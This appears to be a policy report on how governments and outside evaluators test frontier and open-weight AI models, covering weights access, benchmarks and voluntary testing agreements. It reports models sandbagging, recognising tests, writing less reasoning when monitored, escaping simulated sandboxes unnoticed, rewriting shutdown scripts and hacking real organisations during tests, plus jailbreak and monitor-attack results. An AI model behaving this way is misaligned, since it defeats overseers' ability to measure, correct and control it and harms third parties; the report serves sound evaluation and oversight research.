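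Training stopped the sandbagging only when it matched the test. Training the models to stop refusing, or training them on tests where they were not sandbagging, did not work. A reduced-safeguard version may therefore not fully replace fine-tuning, since a developer could remove every refusal and leave the sandbagging untouched. To stop the sandbagging, evaluators would need to train the closed model on examples from their own tests, or give the developer those examples to train on.

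Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than a password lock, and that two sandbaggers built from one base model aren't enough to estimate how often a method works. The threat was still mostly hypothetical when they wrote. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported that AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

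### Test awareness and internal activity

A model can make a test misleading without sandbagging if it behaves better when it suspects that someone is testing it. In 96% of runs during AISI's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Evaluators can therefore hardly ever assume that the model took the situation as real, though the figure does not show that 96% of the results were wrong, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

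AISI could count these cases because the model wrote its suspicions down, but written reasoning may become less useful. In the same round of research, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also recognise a test without writing that down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

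A monitor that checks only a model's actions can also miss misbehaviour. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked what they did. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's report, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

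A model's internal activity provides evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating its alignment audits as tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the internal readings connected test awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. API customers cannot take this measurement. The 43% figure is not directly comparable with the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 because they come from different tests and measure different things.

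*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the 43% also leaves open the most important question, which is how far test awareness changed the model's behaviour and in which direction. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either. Someone with the weights could try to find out by suppressing the internal activity linked to being tested and running the same test again. If the model then behaved much worse, the original result would be too reassuring.

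These tools are still immature. In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report drawing on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) calls white-box methods a promising backstop but does not think they can yet make up for what evaluators are losing elsewhere. Some products already use probes, but more advanced techniques remain experimental. Even simple ones can be hard to interpret, as the false alarms in the sandbagging game show.

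Evaluators can also learn about test awareness without internal access. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise with internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about its limits. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Test awareness is therefore a better reason to distrust a model's good behaviour than to excuse its bad behaviour, and the paper recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

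### Safeguards under alteration

If anyone can download a model, evaluators need to know how tampering affects its safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that alters a model in various ways, then measures how readily the model helps with harmful requests and how capable it still is. Capability matters because a model that complies with everything but has lost its skills is of little use to an attacker. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing before the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

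Prompt tests can't fill this gap for an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to prompt-based attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but cautioned that users who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompt-based attacks.

Evaluators lose less by not having the weights when a model is closed, because outsiders can't alter the weights unless they steal them or the developer sells fine-tuning. The safeguards therefore mainly have to withstand prompts, which evaluators can test through an API with the developer's permission. AISI has measured how long its specialists need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's press release *Inaugural report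 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, though every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen model, a government would still need the developer to alter the weights or let evaluators do so.

### What a download does not provide

Evaluators need hardware, expertise and time to make use of a model's weights. CAISI needed data-centre chips (Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300) to run GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning also requires specialist staff, because finding settings that work for a particular model can take developers weeks or months. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can work much faster with the developer's own code and documentation than by rebuilding everything themselves. The blue team in the sandbagging game had the weights of all five models and 240 person-hours, but did not get round to the experiment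 that would probably have exposed Oak.

With a helpful developer, evaluators can elicit better performance from a model than they could by downloading its weights alone. The developer's engineers know which prompts and tools work best, and they can explain earlier test results and the training data. As a small example, Z.ai's prompt format, which the company happened to publish, added 5–10% to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores.

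A developer's help is most useful when both sides want an accurate result. It is less useful if the government suspects the developer of hiding something, because the developer chooses what to share and prepares the version being tested. Such a government would do better with the weights, even if its engineers needed longer to get the same performance from the model.

### The security cost of publishing weights

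Publishing a model's weights lets criminals and hostile states do everything with them that government evaluators can. The 16 training updates that revealed suppressed biology knowledge would also restore it for someone who wanted to use it. According to *TamperBench*, tampering is becoming more accessible because newer techniques need much less computing, and researchers have proposed dozens of defences in the past several years. Che and colleagues found no defence that both resisted fine-tuning and left the model useful, although they tested only small models.

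A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. If evaluators then discover that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, the developer can only release a safer successor, whereas it could add a filter to a hosted model or switch it off.

Attackers can also use open weights against closed models, by developing a technique on a model they have downloaded and then trying it on one they can only query, as researchers did with GPT-4 and Claude 2. This risk has to be weighed against what outside researchers learn from open models. The unlearning and sandbagging experiments both relied on open-weight models, and both teams published their altered versions so that others could check the work.

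A government laboratory can use a model's weights even if the developer has not released them publicly. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors could work at the developer's offices or through a specially designed remote connection while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. They thought that, with the right legal duties on the auditors, the risk of a leak could fall to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees.

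## Government tests of Chinese models, with and without weights

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of Chinese AI models. For five of them, the weights were already public. CAISI assessed the sixth model, Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI a week after Moonshot launched it and before Moonshot had released the weights. These assessments come closest to a direct comparison of government testing with and without weights, because CAISI worked on all six and reused several of the same tests.

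| Model | Assessment published | Weights at that time | Tests of ability | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Public | At least 8 | Behind American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Public | 8 | Best Chinese model at release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Public | 9 | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Public | 9 | Similar overall to an American model from six months earlier |
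| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not public | 2, both on hacking | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Public for about three weeks | Hacking only | Best open-weight model at hacking |

### Models with public weights

The earliest of the six assessments found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's original R1 solved 16.7% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, its V3.1 solved 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

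CAISI republished those scores in its next assessment, which covered Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot had released that model with open weights on 6 November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking also solved 40% of Cybench, and CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. The assessment tested for censorship by measuring how far the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. The figure was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Evaluators who run the weights themselves can attribute a result like this to the model, whereas an evasive answer on the developer's service might come from a separate filter.

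DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of why governments want to run their own tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In April 2026 CAISI ran the weights on data-centre chips and concluded that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The two sets of results differ largely because DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its nine in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look weak. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, so the private tests probably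 give a fairer picture. But DeepSeek also trailed far behind on a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32% from a subset of the tasks. Prior exposure to the questions therefore can't explain the whole difference.

CAISI combines such scores into one number with item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students. It gives each model a skill level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when skill matches difficulty. On CAISI's chart scale, every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed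 about 93% of the time.

The GLM-5.2 assessment took longer and covered more. CAISI completed it on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. It included nine benchmarks of ability, tests of the model's safeguards, and tests of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried ever succeeded.

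The safeguard tests gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks but lacked the malicious framing. A government that ran only the first test would have thought the safeguards were fairly good.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro separately, without using either developer's own service. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The gap of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from GLM-5.2's results. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attack it got only as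 far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks its scores slightly understate what both models can do, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only a selective set of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, but they did not describe the hosting or say which tests it ruled out.

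One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI awards up to 16 points per flaw, starting with easier steps such as crashing V8. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

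The hardest goal on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, making the target run whatever program the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 did not achieve this for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 on average. Kimi K3's 32% score therefore came entirely from partial progress.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalize setting off alarms.

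These results were enough to answer the most urgent question, how good Kimi K3 was at hacking. It was better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, but far behind the strongest closed models. It attempted the attacks despite its safeguards, so refusals probably did not lower its scores much.

The assessment left out most of what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 earlier that month. It did not cover science, mathematics, general software engineering, agent hijacking, or how readily Kimi K3 answers sensitive questions about biology. Even for hacking, the model's overall score was based only on ExploitBench, and the institutes gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

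That margin probably understates the uncertainty, because a model that is good at attacking V8 may not be equally good at other kinds of hacking. CAISI's figures for two American models suggest that the difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close on ExploitBench, at 38% and 41%, but far apart on the capture-the-flag challenges, at 48% and 71%.

Small differences on ExploitBench also deserve some caution. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, and neither document explains the change. The change is about a third as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

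The institutes attribute their short list of tests to the hosting. Lack of time could also explain it, since they published only a week after the launch, but CAISI seems to have worked just as fast on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The label on that model's first version, 0424, suggests a release on 24 April, and CAISI published results from nine benchmarks on 1 May. This makes the hosting explanation more believable.

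UK AISI and CAISI updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, after the date by which Moonshot had planned to publish the weights. The update did not broaden the testing. The overall hacking score was still based only on ExploitBench, and the text still described the release of the weights as a future event. UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. In early December, CAISI's list of publications on NIST's website had a later entry for GLM-5.3 but no second assessment of Kimi K3.

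### What one success in ten attempts means

Kimi K3's single complete attack on the simulated network illustrates how little a few runs can establish. If every run has the same unknown chance of success, p, a standard 95% interval excludes values of p that would make the observed result very unlikely.

For the lower end, find the p at which the chance of at least one success in ten runs is only 2.5%:

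1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.3%.

For the upper end, find the p at which the chance of one success or none is 2.5%:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 45%.

So Kimi K3 might complete this attack once in several hundred attempts, or almost half the time. An attacker who can keep trying would eventually succeed at either rate, but defenders would have far less time at the higher one.

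The comparison with the strongest models is more reliable. The best two completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model with seven, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, or about 6% for the model with six. The result on arbitrary code execution is stronger. Kimi K3 had zero successes in 41, which gives an interval from 0 to about 9%, while the strongest models succeeded almost half the time.

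Evaluators with the weights can narrow these intervals by running the test more often. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an interval from about 5% to 18%. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 100 runs would cost about $4,600. A hosted service may allow the same number of runs, but the developer decides how many a customer can make and how quickly.

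More runs would not correct an unrealistic test. If the simulated network is easier to attack than real ones, 100 attempts will give a more precise success rate, but that rate will still be higher than it would be on real networks.

### GLM-5.3 after the release of its weights

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the delayed weights. This was therefore not a second case of CAISI publishing results for a model whose weights were still private.

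Other evaluators could check the same model without asking Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but anyone with the weights can repeat the attacks on GLM-5.3.

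Z.ai, by contrast, had said that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Both accounts could be accurate, because the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers and don't apply to a downloaded copy.

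Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is broadly in line with the ExploitBench scores of 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 and 21–24% that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently.

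CAISI had access to GLM-5.3's weights, but its published assessment of that model also covered only hacking. The narrow scope of the Kimi K3 assessment may therefore be due partly to the hosting and partly to the institutes' priorities in the summer of 2026, when hacking was the most pressing concern about new models.

These six assessments can't isolate the effect of having the weights, because they covered different models from three companies, CAISI changed its tests over the year, and only one model was closed when CAISI published. A proper experiment would run the same tests on one model twice, first through the developer's service and then on the downloaded weights. Models with delayed weights, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, make this easy because a government can buy access at launch and repeat the tests on the weights a few weeks later. Matching scores would give governments more reason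 to trust API tests of models that stay closed, while a mismatch would give them some idea of the likely error.

### Testing on a foreign company's servers

When a foreign developer doesn't release the weights, a government can still buy access to the model, but the developer controls the conditions of the test. The government can often agree on these conditions with an American or British company. It has less influence over a company in China, and Chinese authorities may have their own views about what that company should allow.

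An agentic test, in which the model uses tools over many steps, can reveal much more to the developer than a list of questions does. In a simulated network attack, the software sends the model's commands to the target machines and returns the results so that the model can choose its next move. If the model runs on the developer's servers, these commands and results pass through them. Ten long runs could give the developer a fairly complete map of the network, including the flaws that the evaluators planted and the route they expected an attacker to take. The developer could then train its next model on that route, and the network would no longer be a fair test. Testing on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench reveals nothing new, but a developer can train on it before anyone tests the model.

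The version may also change without notice. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared two versions of the model, 0424 and 0813, and found that the later one was substantially safer overall and that its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. A government that tested "DeepSeek V4 Pro" in May and again in September might have tested two quite different models. DeepSeek labelled these versions, but a developer can make smaller changes without announcing them, for instance by serving a compressed copy when demand is high. Evaluators can look for such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions every day, but small changes are hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation.

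Filters are a larger problem because they can make a model look safer and less capable than it is. The same assessment, by Beijing-based Concordia AI, includes the shutdown tests mentioned earlier, in which the 0813 version of a DeepSeek model rewrote the scripts 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them.

Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, so neither percentage reliably estimates how it would behave in real use. The difference between the two percentages is probably more informative, because the model could have recognised the test in both conditions.

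The guardrails also made the model harder for Concordia AI to trick. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. Biology is also where governments are likely to be most reluctant to send their best questions to a foreign company, so an API test could be least reliable for biology, where the stakes are highest.

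When a filter blocks a request, evaluators can see and count the refusal. If the service quietly passes difficult requests to a weaker model or shortens the answers, evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill. They would need the developer's logs or the weights to tell the difference.

Terms of use are another obstacle, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use their models for hacking or weapons work, which are the subjects of these tests. A government laboratory that breaks the terms risks losing its account and may worry about breaching a contract under foreign law. If it asked for an exemption, the company would learn about the tests.

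A company can also ruin a test by blocking the evaluators' account before they finish. Suppose evaluators plan ten runs and the company closes their account after four, all of which failed. The 95% interval for the model's success rate is then 0 to about 60%, which is almost useless. Opening new accounts may allow more runs, but the evaluators could not be sure that each account received the same model version and filters.

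Evaluators would avoid several of these problems by renting the model from another company, and UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro show that they don't have to use the developer's service. Once weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model, so a government without enough chips can hire a host in its own country. If the weights stay private, only hosts chosen by the developer can offer it, and Chinese developers may have no such partner abroad.

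Governments could also rely on evaluators in the developer's country. DeepSeek commissioned the Concordia AI assessment, but Concordia AI designed the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. They agreed beforehand on a fee that didn't depend on the results. These are reasonable protections, and the assessment included findings unfavorable to DeepSeek. Still, a foreign government can't choose the questions or repeat the work, and it will get another assessment only if a developer commissions one.

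## How voluntary pre-release testing of closed models works

Five companies have agreed to let CAISI test their AI models before public release: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They often give CAISI access to a version that customers can't buy, with the safeguards weakened or removed. The arrangement is voluntary, so the developer decides when testing can begin, which version CAISI gets, and whether to release the model afterwards.

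### The American agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two sides intend to do, and courts usually can't enforce it.

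The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from the press release that announced them, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

- CAISI can evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards, and do related research.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
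- Experts from other parts of the government can join the evaluations. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

Classified testing lets evaluators ask secret questions about weapons, which they generally can't send to a company's commercial servers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements support such testing, so some tests may well take place elsewhere.

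CAISI has not published the agreements, so outsiders don't know how much notice a developer has to give, how long CAISI keeps its access, whether it must receive the version that goes on sale, or who can stop it from publishing the results. The five agreements may also have different terms. Publishing a minimum notice period probably wouldn't help an attacker, though there are good reasons to keep test questions secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released that either when CBS News reported on the matter in September.

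Meta was not among the five companies. In June 2026 the White House was pressing it to submit its models for review, and an agreement seemed close (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). No public source confirms that Meta signed one. It did sign the broader White House accord in September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories, which do not include Amazon. Amazon also has no publicly known testing agreement with CAISI.

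Meta and Amazon have both let outsiders evaluate them in other ways. METR lists them among its partners in pilot risk assessments, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI can download Amazon's Ergo, so the missing agreement matters less for that model than for Meta's Muse Spark, which is closed.

### From notice to release

Suppose one of the five companies plans to launch a model in two months. CAISI can't begin testing until the company tells it about the model, because CAISI may not otherwise know the model exists. If the company waits until two weeks before the launch, CAISI will have to drop some tests or finish them after it.

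The company then chooses a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time than a late one, but it is more likely to differ from the model that customers eventually use. For example, if the company spends another month training the model on hacking exercises, CAISI will have tested a weaker model than the one released. If the company supplies the final version, CAISI can repeat a few tests on it to see whether the scores have changed.

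The company also prepares the reduced-safeguard version. It can switch off separate filters fairly easily, but to weaken refusals that are part of the weights, it has to train the model further. That training could leave some refusals in place or damage the skills that CAISI wants to measure. Evaluators can spot leftover refusals by reading transcripts. They have more trouble confirming that the copy is otherwise the same model, and largely rely on the company for this.

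Once CAISI has access, it can choose its own tests and set up the machines that the model will attack. This stage can harm people outside the test, because the model may be very good at hacking and has few safeguards left. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside evaluation partner built all of these tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

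Anthropic was slow to find all four incidents. It discovered three by searching about 141,000 transcripts with AI agents, but the search missed some tests that also had internet access. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light in August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. Evaluators would do better to check the network connection before a test than to look for damage months later.

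After the test, CAISI reports its findings to the company privately. CAISI has to decide how much detail to share, which may be difficult if the test questions were classified and the company's engineers lack security clearances. Engineers who learn only that the model did too well on a biology test can't do much to fix the problem.

The company decides what to do with the findings. It can strengthen the filters, limit who may use the model, delay the launch, or go ahead without changes. NIST describes the agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", and none of the published terms lets CAISI block a release. Some models that CAISI had tested were still unreleased in May 2026. NIST didn't say why, and some of them may not have been ready, so the tests didn't necessarily delay them.

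CAISI can test the model again after launch, when the filters are running and the developer may have changed the model. Even so, testing timed around the launch misses some of the risk, because a company's staff may use a new model for months before customers do, and a thief could steal it during that time. A January 2025 essay on METR's *Updates* page argues that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. METR later ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026.

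### UK AISI's tests of closed models

UK AISI also tests closed models with the developers' consent. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both describe the cooperation in general terms and are not legally binding. In practice, AISI has obtained versions of American models that ordinary customers can't use.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 is the best documented. It was the hacking exercise described earlier, in which the model affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Anthropic, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

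AISI published an incident report on 4 August 2026, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

The safeguards on Anthropic's general releases could have stopped the hacking attempt before it reached anyone else's systems, so a customer might never have seen this behaviour. AISI saw it because Anthropic had agreed to a test without those safeguards. The public also found out, which is unusual for this kind of test.

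AISI also tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release and afterwards published the results on test awareness and sandbox escapes described earlier. Its findings on both models included much more than a score.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how cooperation from developers can change the results of an ordinary hacking test. UK AISI and CAISI compared the Chinese model with closed American ones, which they tested with system-level safeguards disabled. The public versions have those safeguards on. Each attempt on the simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The best two closed models completed the attack in more than half of their attempts. Someone running the same test through a public API might have recorded mostly refusals and concluded that these models were bad at hacking.

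The two institutes therefore tested American models more thoroughly than Kimi K3, whose hosting limited the tests, even though Kimi K3's weights were due to be released within days and the American models' weights may never be public.

Evaluators can do less with the filters disabled than they could with the weights, because disabling the filters does not stop a model from sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. In the auditing game, stopping it required training the model on examples from the test itself. Neither the published terms of the American agreements nor the Kimi K3 assessment mentions evaluators training a closed model this way.

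### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are a good guide to how confidential access works, because METR publishes the conditions it accepted. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has an internal version and a shorter public one, and METR has reviewed parts of both.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. They worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

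METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capability will weaken as the models improve.

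The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version still can't examine these examples, so they have to trust METR to correct their view of the monitoring.

METR had much deeper access for its next project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week each, that is roughly 1,100 hours of work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use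 of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow that range.

For this project, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same project, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

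The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report gave a defensible summary that left out something important. It said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

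METR's reviews can also lead a company to revise its claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. Government feedback may have similar effects, but CAISI's feedback is private, so outsiders can't trace them.

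Some of METR's work would have been impossible with downloaded weights alone, because it tested monitoring systems that belong to the companies and that no one publishes with a model. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic earlier that year, with similar results.

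Deep access also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government laboratory that holds unreleased models or classified results would be an even more attractive target.

### How much governments publish

CAISI has more access to American closed models than the public does, but it publishes more about Chinese models. A count of the detailed reports described so far, plus two earlier American ones, shows the difference. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is counted once for each institute.

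| Institute | Reports on Chinese models | Reports on closed American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, including its years as the US AI Safety Institute | 6 | 2, both in 2024 |
| UK AISI, in 2026 | 2 | At least 3 |

The two American reports cover an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). The institute wrote both with its British counterpart before the change of administration. UK AISI's three reports are the incident report on Mythos 5, the longer investigation that followed, and the research on monitoring, which covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

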